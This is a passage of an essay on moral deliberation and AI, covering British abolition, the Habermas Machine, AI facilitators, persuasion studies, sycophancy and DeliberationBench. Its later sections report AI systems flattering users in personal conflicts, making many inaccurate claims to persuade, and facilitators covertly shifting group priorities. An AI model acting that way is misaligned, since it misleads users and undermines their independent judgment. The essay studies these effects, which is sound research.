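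Fishkin and colleagues don't think this undermines the purpose of a deliberative poll, which is to find out what people think when the arguments are fresh in their minds. That may be enough for advising a government, but the reversal is more of a problem for anyone who hopes that discussion will gradually bring people to agree. In the toy model of persuasion, convergence requires that people who find the right view hardly ever lose it. Most of the change in the Dallas participants' views on immigration was gone by the following summer, which was a loss if the weekend had made their views truer and a recovery if it had misled them.

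### What ended British slavery

In all these experiments, people disagree about which answers are right. Hardly anyone now disputes that slavery is wrong, so the history of its abolition can show how a society's moral beliefs became truer. The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson used this history in a 2014 lecture to argue that social movements achieved what moral argument alone had not.

By the 1780s, Christians had lived with slavery and the arguments against it for centuries. Anderson thinks that power distorts moral judgment. People who profit from an injustice easily believe that they are entitled to it, and they seldom have to listen to those who suffer from it. In her view, organised action by the people making a moral claim and their allies corrects this distortion, because it makes the claim hard to ignore. Better arguments don't correct it, because the powerful also decide which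 arguments deserve an answer.

Many people in Britain took such action. In 1792, about 390,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade. Thomas Clarkson, who helped found the campaign, estimated that 300,000 people gave up West Indian sugar. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, toured the country with his bestselling autobiography. At the end of 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica rose in revolt, and Parliament passed its abolition law less than two years later.

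One reply is that most of this action was a way of arguing. Signing a petition or giving up sugar was voluntary, so the campaigners first had to persuade hundreds of thousands of people who would gain nothing from abolition. Pressure can explain why a member of Parliament voted for a law, but not why his constituents believed slavery was wrong. On this account, the movement took the argument to people who hadn't heard it, and let them hear it from someone like Equiano. Habermas could say that this brought the debate closer to his conditions, under which everyone affected may speak.

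A comparison with the United States supports both Anderson and this reply. American abolitionists used many of the same arguments in the 1830s. They convinced a growing minority in the North, but white Southerners, whose economy depended on slavery, increasingly defended it as a positive good, and it took a war to end slavery in the South. Argument seems to have worked on people with little at stake, but not on most of those with a lot to lose.

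Organised pressure doesn't favour the truth by itself, since the planters organised too and helped to delay abolition for decades. Anderson's case is stronger if what matters most about a movement is who takes part. Even America in One Room fell short by that standard, because it invited only registered voters. No undocumented immigrants took part when the participants discussed whether undocumented immigrants should have to leave the country.

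## What AI mediators and questioners do to group deliberation

An AI system can question people before a group discussion, take part in the discussion, or write the text the group votes on at the end. Since 2023, researchers have tried all three, mostly with strangers discussing political or moral questions online. They have measured whether people agree more, treat each other better, or give better reasons. A group can improve on one of these measures without improving on the others, and even a group that improves on all three can still be wrong about the moral question.

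One of the first large experiments aimed to make online political conversations more civil. In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues had Americans who disagreed about gun policy chat online while a language model suggested more considerate ways to phrase their messages. According to The Decoder, the suggestions made the conversations less divisive and improved their quality, but didn't change people's views on policy.

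### How the Habermas Machine works

The Habermas Machine is designed to produce agreement instead. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built it at Google DeepMind and tested it in Britain (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). They named it after Habermas because of his theory that people who reason together under ideal conditions will agree. But its method comes from mediators who meet each side of a dispute privately before proposing terms, and the participants never talk to each other.

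In a typical session, five people consider a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each spends five minutes privately writing an opinion, which averages 65 words. A language model uses all five opinions to write 16 candidate statements for the group. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, using only what that person wrote. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes and picks a winner.

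The system repeats this process to produce several winning statements, which the participants rank. Each person privately writes a critique of the top-ranked statement. The system uses the critiques to draft new statements, and the participants rank those too. Finally, they choose between the top-ranked original statement and the top-ranked revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

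Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model from 2022 that is far behind current ones. Tessler and colleagues trained the first model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the second on how those participants had ranked statements. The second model gives each statement a score, *r*, for each person. Its training assumes that someone prefers statement A to statement B with probability

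$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

If A scores one point higher than B for a person, the model predicts about a 73% chance that she prefers A. This special training seems to matter, because the system did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was only given instructions.

The system counts the votes with the Schulze method, which compares the statements two at a time. Suppose five people are choosing between three statements about how to allocate kidneys. Statement A puts waiting time first, C puts match quality first, and B combines the two.

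| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 2 | C | B | A |
| 1 | B | A | C |

B beats A by three votes to two, because the two people who like C best and the one who likes B best all prefer B to A. B also beats C by three votes to two, so it wins even though only one person ranks it first. If people could vote only for their favourite, B would come last.

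Sometimes no candidate beats all the others, as in the majority cycle between Priya, Leo and Marta. The Schulze method then compares chains of victories, judging each chain by its narrowest victory. It also stops near-copies from splitting the vote. Suppose the system wrote three slightly different versions of a statement that three of the five people preferred. If people voted only for their favourite, those three could split their votes among the versions and lose to a statement that the other two preferred.

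None of these steps checks whether an opinion is true or well argued. Participants' ratings of the quality of each statement's argument played a small part in the training, but the system has no other standard of quality. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that if people's opinions are ill-informed or harmful, the group statement may be too. If five Jamaican planters had used the system in 1780 to discuss the people they enslaved, it would have searched for the wording the planters liked best.

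### How much agreement it produced

The research involved 5,734 people. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for each statement that the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for their greater length. People outside the groups found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but didn't think they summarised the opinions more fairly or were more likely to include the minority's view.

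The mediators were amateurs, and this comparison left out the critique round, so we can't tell from it how well a person would have revised a draft after hearing objections. Revision seems to have mattered more than who wrote the first draft. In three other sets of groups, with 1,692 people in total, participants preferred the revised statement over the original 64–68% of the time. To test whether they preferred it only because they had put effort into criticising the original, the researchers ran 50 more groups in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine ignored them in some of the new statements. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques above those that didn't.

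People's own positions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 60. This score rose by about eight points on average. In the first of the three sets, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. In another 75 groups, people read and rated each other's opinions without mediation, and their agreement did not change.

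That last comparison shows that the machine did better than having people read five short paragraphs, but not that it does better than conversation, which brought most of the groups in Buenos Aires to a shared rating in two minutes. It is also unclear whether an AI has to write the statement. Participants' views converged similarly in the rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement, which suggests that any well-written common text might have this effect.

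The initial majority grew more often than the minority did, in 29% to 32% of rounds compared with 20% to 26%. Yet the statements seem to have given minority opinions at least proportionate weight. These opinions made up 29% of the total, and from an analysis of the wording, Tessler and colleagues estimate that they had a weight of 29% in the original statements and 36% in the revised ones. But even a fair statement can make it obvious to a dissenter that she is outnumbered.

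The researchers then held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. In three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023, small groups used the machine to discuss the same nine questions. Agreement within groups rose as before. On five questions, there was also some evidence that groups that had no contact with each other moved in the same direction. The table shows the percentage of participants who supported each position.

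| Position | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60 | 75 |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39 | 51 |
| Encourage national pride | 42 | 57 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77 | 85 |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75 | 80 |

The evidence is strong for the first two shifts and marginal for the other three. Views on Brexit did not change. The shifts are what people who expect reflection to bring convergence would hope to see, but they could also come from a bias in the AI that all the groups used. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further towards a position when the AI's statements favoured it. They found no reliable link, though they could have missed a weak one. They also checked only which side a statement favoured, and an AI could influence people just as much by leaving out a consideration. The participants heard no experts,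 so nobody else would have supplied it.

### Objections to the machine and its name

In *AI and Deliberation. Moving from Sophisticated Polling to the Order of Discourse*, Reber considers the machine's name a misinterpretation of Habermas and thinks such systems are more like sophisticated surveys than deliberation. This is partly right, because participants exchange reasons only through the machine, which determines which reasons reach the rest of the group. But participants do weigh each other's reasons when they criticise a draft.

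Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, develops this objection in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM. He imagines people sitting in separate pods and making policy by interacting only with the machine. In his view, people come to understand each other's values partly through the friction and emotion of arguing in person, which the machine removes. He objects that the researchers did not measure whether participants came to respect, trust or understand each other. The machine may therefore have produced wording that everyone could accept without addressing the underlying dispute. Sætra also worries that people who consider an AI neutral will examine its statements less critically.

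*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several other criticisms. Volpe argues that Habermas did not think people should organise a discussion around reaching consensus, so training a system to produce consensus may conflict with his theory. Palomo Hernández points out that the training data, the target and the way of combining opinions all build in a view of what deliberation is for. For example, suppose the kidney vote used the rule, found in some elections, that eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes. B would drop out, its one supporter's vote would go to A, and the group would recommend putting waiting time first. The developer's choice of voting rule can therefore determine a moral recommendation even if nobody's opinion changes.

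In a later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, the machine's developers (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) respond to many of these concerns. They accept that people who never meet miss a chance to build trust and empathy, but say participants can be more honest because nobody will judge them for their opinions. They add that participants in the original study often reported learning about other views and almost never felt unwanted pressure to change their own. They also don't think common ground requires consensus. A statement could set out what the group agrees on and what it still disputes, which would be close to meta-consensus. To make the machine fairer, they suggest showing people its predictions of how they would rank the statements, so that they can correct mistakes.

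Their main argument for the Habermas Machine is that it could involve many more people. They begin with the American system for allocating kidneys, which improved after patients and experts debated hard trade-offs in public consultations. The process took 20 years. They suggest that, with a system like the Habermas Machine, a thousand residents could split into 100 tables of ten. The machine would produce a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for everyone.

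The team has not tested this. They admit that statements written to win the approval of very large groups might be short and bland. The Canadian recommendation for "safeguards/flexibility" shows how easily this happens even with about thirty people. They also note that some participants might misstate their opinions to influence the result. Both problems would probably be worse in a real consultation, where the text could become policy.

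### Facilitators in live discussions

The most similar later study tested AI in live conversations, and its results were less encouraging. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people chatted in groups of three about how to divide money between charities for causes such as humanitarian relief, global health and conservation. The researchers donated $7,200, and groups that agreed more had more influence over where it went.

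In the larger of two experiments, each of 225 groups held three five-minute discussions. One had an AI facilitator that summarised what people said, one had an AI facilitator that checked for common problems, such as people drifting off topic or agreeing too early, and one had no facilitator. Neither kind of AI facilitator significantly increased agreement, but participants preferred the discussions that had one.

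The reason they gave most often was that the AI made the discussion more inclusive. But Parisi and colleagues analysed the transcripts and surveys and found that participation had not become more equal. They also found that facilitators had shifted the share of money going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, and that participants trusted the process more in the conditions where this happened. This supports Sætra's concern about perceived neutrality. The analysis that revealed the steering was unplanned, so someone should repeat it. If the result holds up, an AI can change a group's moral priorities without increasing agreement or losing the group's trust.

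Unlike the Habermas Machine study, this one used general-purpose models with written instructions as facilitators and gave them only five minutes. Every group also had an incentive to agree, which left less for a facilitator to add. Still, the results give reason not to assume that any capable chatbot will help a group find common ground.

A slower format may work better. *Beyond Moderation*, a Stanford working paper, describes an online system in which people discuss an issue in rounds. Between rounds, an AI writes a consensus statement for them to vote on and suggests what to discuss next. Participants had more nuanced conversations and preferred both the conversations and their outcomes, especially if they had started with extreme views. Given Parisi and colleagues' findings, though, people's preference for an AI-assisted discussion is weak evidence that it was better. The system also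 picks topics on which agreement is already emerging. This is efficient for a group that has to write a joint text, but it leads people away from whatever divides them most, which may be what they most need to discuss in a moral dispute.

An AI can also look for arguments that nobody has made and add them to the discussion. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tests one such bot, ArgumentBot, which broadened the range of arguments even when people knew it was an AI. In the Canadian sessions, a bot like this could have kept raising the concerns of people on dialysis, who had no vote. But somebody would still have to decide which missing arguments to add, since a bot could in principle add any number of bad ones.

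### Asking questions before people meet

A Socratic assistant can also prepare people individually before they talk as a group without it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans. Everyone read a short neutral text about one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work to receive Medicaid, or letting police use live facial recognition in public. Some then spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed the policy by text in 391 groups of three, with no AI.

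Li and colleagues scored the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which Steenbergen and colleagues designed for parliamentary debates in 2003, drawing on Habermas's ethics. The version Li and colleagues used scores each relevant message on how well it justifies its claims and what kind of justification it offers. It also scores engagement with others, attempts to build consensus, and respect for social groups, other people's demands and counterarguments. Someone who writes only "I'm against it" scores low. One participant scored high by granting that facial recognition has advantages but arguing that the police could get them by searching footage after a crime, with a warrant.

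Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored an average of 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video (*d* = 0.31). About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the middle video group. The chatbot groups also scored higher than those who had reflected alone (*d* = 0.27), mainly because they justified their claims better. Reflecting alone made no detectable difference.

The improvement was somewhat larger in groups whose members disagreed at the start (*d* = 0.38 compared with the video). The chatbot did not help the 88 groups whose members started without opposing views, which is unfortunate because like-minded groups are the ones that tend to polarize.

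Google's Gemma 4, the language model that had questioned the participants, also did the scoring, so its scores may be biased towards the style of argument it had encouraged. Li and colleagues considered the scores reliable after comparing them with those of another Google model and with human ratings of 108 messages. Ratings of whole discussions by people who didn't know which groups had used the chatbot would be more convincing.

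Even a perfect scorer would measure how people argue, not whether they are right. In 1833, a member of Parliament who defended compensation for slaveholders with two careful reasons and a courteous reply to his critics would have scored higher on this index than someone who said only that slavery was an outrage.

Compared with reflecting alone, the chatbot also slightly increased people's empathy for opponents and their sense of understanding them. Most of the self-reported advantages disappeared once everyone had taken part in a discussion, but the difference in empathy remained. People who had reflected alone held more extreme views afterwards than those who had watched the video, as Mercier and Sperber's theory would predict.

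The chatbot affected when people changed their minds more than how much they changed them, as the table shows. The last row gives the average change in people's ratings, in either direction, on a seven-point scale.

| | Chatbot | Reflecting alone | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30% | 23% | 17% |
| Moved between for, neutral and against before the discussion | 14% | 7% | 6% |
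| Average change by the end of the discussion | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

By the end, people in all three conditions had moved by about the same amount and in the same direction. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot did not steer people, which seems reasonable. The result also means the better arguments in the chatbot groups didn't lead to noticeably different verdicts. Because everyone in a group had received the same preparation, the experiment didn't test groups in which only one or two members had used the chatbot, which would be common in practice.

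### Moderation without better arguments

*Beyond argumentation*, another Stanford working paper, reports two experiments with about 5,000 people on an online deliberation platform. According to Braley's (2025) registration, *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, the first experiment was about whether Americans with mental illnesses should be allowed to buy guns. Some people answered an AI's questions about their position. Others wrote a paragraph alone, talked to an AI about their feelings, had an AI correct their grammar, or just waited. The grammar condition controls for the effect of getting AI help that doesn't change the content of people's arguments.

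The researchers planned to measure how thoughtful people's arguments were and whether their positions became less extreme. The Socratic questions moderated extreme positions compared with the other activities. In the second experiment, which compared the questions only with grammar correction, they had a similar effect on people with extreme views about abortion, handguns and voter identification. Those who were asked the questions also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. The effects had partly faded a month later.

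The Stanford analysis of people's conversations with the AI suggests that they moderated their views because they considered other perspectives more, not because their arguments improved. This is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' finding that justifications improved, but that team scored what people said to each other in a live discussion. Perhaps considering an opponent's perspective does little to improve people's arguments until they have to answer an opponent.

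Considering more perspectives is a gain because it is part of understanding a moral question. But the people whose views moderated most had little confidence in them at the start and tended to follow cues from political leaders, which suggests that the questions mostly changed the views of people who were easily swayed. Moderation is also an odd measure of success for moral questions, and the designers of CONSIDER reject it. For example, immediate abolition of slavery was an extreme position in 1780, and a conversation that moved a supporter towards the middle would have made his view worse.

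### An AI teammate and a driverless car

*When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025) describes another experiment, in which 217 university students discussed how to program a driverless car for an unavoidable accident. The car could protect its passengers, protect pedestrians, or treat all lives equally. Some students worked in groups of three, and others in pairs with an AI based on GPT-5 that posed as a third student. In some groups the AI was supportive and looked for consensus, and in others it was sceptical and questioned what people said. The researchers told the students about the AI only afterwards.

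With the supportive AI, students more often gave reasons for their claims and acknowledged the limits of those claims. The sceptical AI slightly broadened the range of moral concerns they raised. Groups with either AI stayed on topic better than all-human groups. A critic can make people defensive, and two students who think a stranger is being difficult may not bother to answer well. This may explain why the sceptic didn't improve the arguments more, as people who think reasoning works best against opposition might have expected. The AI groups had two human members instead of three, so some of their difference from the all-human groups may not be due to the AI.

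The students' final choices depended mainly on their initial views and hardly at all on which kind of group they were in. Their first choices may already have been well founded, or the AI may have helped them find better reasons for what they were going to choose anyway. Researchers could test this by having the AI present an argument that ought to change people's minds, such as evidence that one of the three rules would kill more people of every kind, and seeing whether students who argue well respond to it more than students who don't.

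### Moral correctness

None of these experiments measured whether people's moral views became truer. But many moral views rest partly on factual beliefs, so researchers could get some evidence by testing whether a mediated group ends up with fewer false factual beliefs. The Habermas Machine can't be expected to reduce false beliefs because it doesn't check facts, but a mediator that gave people reliable information might.

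Researchers could also change only the AI. For example, 300 groups could discuss how to allocate kidneys, with 100 groups using each of three developers' mediators. If groups with one mediator mostly favour waiting time and groups with another mostly favour the best match, either some groups have been led astray or the question has no single answer. If all three sets of groups converge on the same rule, that is better evidence that the arguments persuaded them, though the mediators might still share a bias. Parisi and colleagues compared facilitators from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in their smaller experiment, so the method is practical. For questions as important as who gets a kidney, this comparison would be worth making before any one mediator becomes standard.

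## Whether AI changes moral views by good arguments or by other means

People who change their minds after talking to an AI may have heard a good reason, or may just have followed a confident recommendation. Better arguments can win only if people respond more to good reasons than to bad ones. Researchers can test this by keeping an AI's recommendation the same and changing or removing the reasons it gives. If people follow the recommendation just as readily without any reasons, the reasons didn't persuade them.

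### Advice with and without reasons

Suppose you have promised to sell your laptop to your uncle for $200, then find you could get $300 for it online. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave British adults this dilemma and others like it, along with four sentences of advice from GPT-4o. Some people read that keeping the promise would build trust, while others read that the uncle would probably understand and that the extra $100 would be useful.

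In the first experiment, with 189 people, those who read the selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale than those who read the altruistic advice. Some believed ChatGPT had written the advice, and others believed a philosopher with a PhD had. They rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the supposed source made no detectable difference to their answers.

In the second experiment, 490 people first asked an AI for advice about other problems. The researchers had instructed the AI to give some of them useless advice. For example, it advised one person whose teammates weren't doing their share to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy at least three kinds of potted plant. Everyone then read sensible advice about one of the moral dilemmas. The people who had received useless advice earlier moved towards the sensible advice as much as the others did.

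The third experiment makes it less likely that this result came from people judging the advice on its merits. The AI gave its moral recommendation with good reasons, with no reasons or with absurd ones. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, although absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people decide for each response whether to defer to AI, and do so as long as the advice seems good enough.

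Reasons may still matter in other cases. Most people know why they should keep promises, so they can supply the reasons when advice gives none, but they couldn't do that for an unexplained recommendation about epitope matching for kidneys. People's ability to reject absurd reasons also gives them only limited protection, since few bad moral arguments are as obviously bad as one about potted plants. The experiments measured moral views immediately after the advice, so they don't show how long the changes lasted.

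Earlier work used more dramatic cases. In 2023, Krügel and colleagues found that people's judgments about trolley problems moved towards a language model's advice. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a similar result among 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human moral advisors more than AI, but still adjusted their judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it appealed to moral rules rather than consequences. Distrust of AI therefore seems to do little to stop it from influencing people's judgments.

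### Persuasion by volume

The largest experiments concern policy views. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

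The researchers told the models to use one of eight strategies. Presenting facts and evidence worked best, shifting people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Reframing the issue in terms of the listener's own moral values worked worse than this basic instruction. Tailoring the arguments to the person's opinions or background added less than half a point.

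Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. But the settings that produced more claims often produced less accurate ones. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the settings the researchers estimate to be most persuasive, the AI made 22 claims per conversation and about 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of six claims and 16% across all settings.

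The falsehoods don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce many claims runs out of good ones.

Each model argued for only one side, which can mislead people even when the facts it gives are good reasons, as they often are. Suppose a question is evenly balanced, with 30 equally strong arguments for giving kidneys to the best match and 30 for counting waiting time. A listener knows two arguments on each side, and a chatbot then gives her 20 new ones for the best match. She will now strongly favor the best match, even if she weighs each argument correctly.

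The weak results for moral reframing also make it harder to apply the study to moral views. A person can come to support a policy because she has changed her mind about its effects, while her values stay the same.

### AI against expert persuaders

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled human persuaders who had money at stake. Its 6,923 participants chatted by text without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten British policies that everyone argued about, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

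The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved people's agreement on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional charity canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
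| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching consisted of eight hours with a tool that let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their small gain in persuasiveness could be due to chance. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

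The number of claims seems to have mattered more than their accuracy. Across 13 combinations of persuader and setting, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People also seemed largely unable to spot false claims. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to that partner's share of inaccurate claims.

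It is unclear why making more claims persuades people more. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one point that matters to a given listener. In both cases people would be responding to reasons, though perhaps false ones. They might also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, which is a poor reason to change one's mind.

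AI also had more influence than human canvassers on what people did. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. In the 2025 study, roughly 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. Participants in both studies were paid volunteers, and people may be harder to persuade when they aren't paid to keep reading. The 2026 study used only text conversations between strangers, and someone the listener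 knows and trusts might do better against AI.

Changes in factual beliefs may last longer. According to Landes and colleagues, a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues found that short conversations with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% on average, and that the reduction hadn't changed significantly two months later. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint, also led by Costello, which found that language models can convince people to believe conspiracy theories too.

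### AI that takes the user's side

Chatbots often agree too readily with people who ask them for personal advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all 2,000 writers had behaved badly, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. When people asked for more general advice, the models endorsed their actions 48% more often than human advisors did. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, so these rates may be out of date.

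To test how such agreement affects users, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. According to the preprint of the same name (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

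People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were half a point less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. They also trusted the agreeable version more and rated its answers higher.

In two other experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. The effects on certainty and willingness to repair were larger. In the experiment that tested it, these effects didn't depend on whether people thought an AI or a human had written the reply. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreement.

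These experiments compare agreeable replies with critical ones, and some of the difference may come from the critical replies making people doubt themselves. A neutral comparison is difficult because, as Cheng and colleagues found, people often take neutral replies as approval. But the agreeable replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A user who hears only her own side lacks reasons she needs to judge her conduct. The experiments measured moral views and intentions immediately after the conversation, so they can't show whether the effects lasted.

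### Deliberative polls as a benchmark

People who disagree about a policy can't settle whether an AI's influence is good by looking at which way it moves its users, but they might agree on a fair process to compare it with. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt propose deliberative polls in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, an essay for the Cosmos Institute, which helped to fund their work. They think talking to an AI should change a person's views in roughly the same way as taking part in a deliberative poll on the same topic.

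Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, tested six language models against this standard. They had 4,088 Americans each chat with one of the models. Most participants discussed policy proposals from four earlier polls, and the rest discussed travel. The 65 proposals covered topics such as taxes, energy, voting and how chatbots should behave. The researchers encouraged participants to treat the model as a discussion partner and did not tell the model to persuade them.

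Average views tended to move in the same direction as they had in the deliberative polls, but not among people who had only talked about travel. The six models had similar effects. However, the polls had reduced the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, while the AI conversations left it about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest the models may have been more sycophantic than people with opposing political views are. They measured policy views right after the chat, so the results don't show how long the changes lasted.

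Kroner Dale and colleagues openly assume that people in deliberative polls change their minds mainly for good reasons, and the benchmark depends on this assumption. It is hard to confirm because the America in One Room questionnaires couldn't separate the effect of moral reasons from that of facts or sympathy.

A poll and a chatbot might also agree because they draw on the same sources. Experts choose the information for a poll's briefing materials, and language models learn from a great deal of expert writing. If most experts favoured geothermal energy, both would probably move people towards it, whether or not the experts were right. Kroner Dale and colleagues also accept that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments, and the persuasion experiments make this a realistic concern.

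An AI could also do badly on the benchmark because it influenced people in a better way than the poll did. Suppose researchers had used the Canadian kidney sessions, which excluded people with kidney disease, as their standard. A chatbot that explained what years of dialysis are like might make people give more weight to waiting time than the Canadians did. This would count as a discrepancy on the benchmark, although it might be an improvement. For this reason, Hewitt and colleagues don't want developers to train models to match the polls, and recommend investigating any large differences. The benchmark could then help identify suspicious influence, but it can't show that a model persuades people with good reasons.

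### Narrower views and weaker reasoning

The similarity between the six models suggests that using several chatbots might add less variety than people expect. Models may also share a bias on moral questions. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that they consistently favour inaction in moral dilemmas and answer "no" more often than "yes". If so, a user who asks "Should I report my friend?" and one who asks "Should I keep quiet about my friend?" might both be told "no". Many people could then drift towards the same verdict, or towards whichever verdict their wording favoured.

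In *DeliberationBench*, though, people's views spread out slightly instead of becoming more alike, but not clearly more than the views of people who had only talked about travel. The researchers measured people's verdicts but not the range of their reasons, so participants could have kept disagreeing while relying on fewer considerations. There is some evidence of narrowing outside moral questions. In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that when writers used ideas from AI, readers judged their short stories to be better, but the stories were more similar to each other. By contrast, ArgumentBot broadened the range of arguments in online discussions because it was designed to add missing ones. So AI may narrow or widen the range of moral reasons people consider, depending on what developers ask it to do.

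None of these experiments tested whether people reason better or worse about morals after months of using AI. Cheng and colleagues claim in their title that sycophancy "promotes dependence", but their evidence for this is people's stated intentions. Those who talked to the agreeable AI were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions.

The best comparison may be a study of mathematics practice, in which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students access to GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without one, but did 17% worse on an exam taken without the chatbot. Another version gave hints instead of answers and largely avoided this harm. Moral reasoning may not work the same way, but the result supports the idea behind the Socratic assistant, that a system is less likely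 to weaken people's skills if it makes them do the thinking.

### Which changes of mind become more likely

In the toy model of persuasion, *a* is the chance of switching to the right view and *b* is the chance of switching away from it. AI increases the long-run share of people who are right only if it raises *a* relative to *b*.

Most of these experiments report only a change in an average, which isn't enough to work out *a* and *b*. Suppose 40 out of 100 people hold the right view before talking to an AI and 44 do afterwards. The AI might have convinced six of the 60 who were wrong and misled two of the 40 who were right. In that case, *a* is 0.10, *b* is 0.05 and the long-run share is 67%. Or it might have convinced 12 and misled eight, so *a* and *b* are both 0.20 and the long-run share is 50%. The poll benchmark has this problem even if the polls always move people in the right direction.

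The table gives a rough reading of each kind of evidence.

| What the AI did | Kind of view | Latest measurement | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave advice on everyday dilemmas | Moral | Same session | Raises *a* and *b* |
| Argued for a policy | Policy | 5 to 10 months | Raises *a* and *b* |
| Discussed conspiracy theories | Factual | 2 months | Raises *a* or *b*, depending on the AI's side |
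| Sided with the user in a conflict | Moral | Same session | Lowers *a*, and probably *b* |
| Discussed policies from earlier polls | Policy | Same session | Unclear |

The policy experiments probably raised both, because the models argued successfully for liberal and conservative positions and accuracy had little influence on the outcome. In the second moral advice experiment, selfish advice changed people's answers by 22 points on average and altruistic advice by 15. If keeping the promise was right, the AI's advice moved people further toward the wrong answer than toward the right one. But people who already meant to keep the promise had less room to move in that direction, so the difference may not reflect the strength of the advice.

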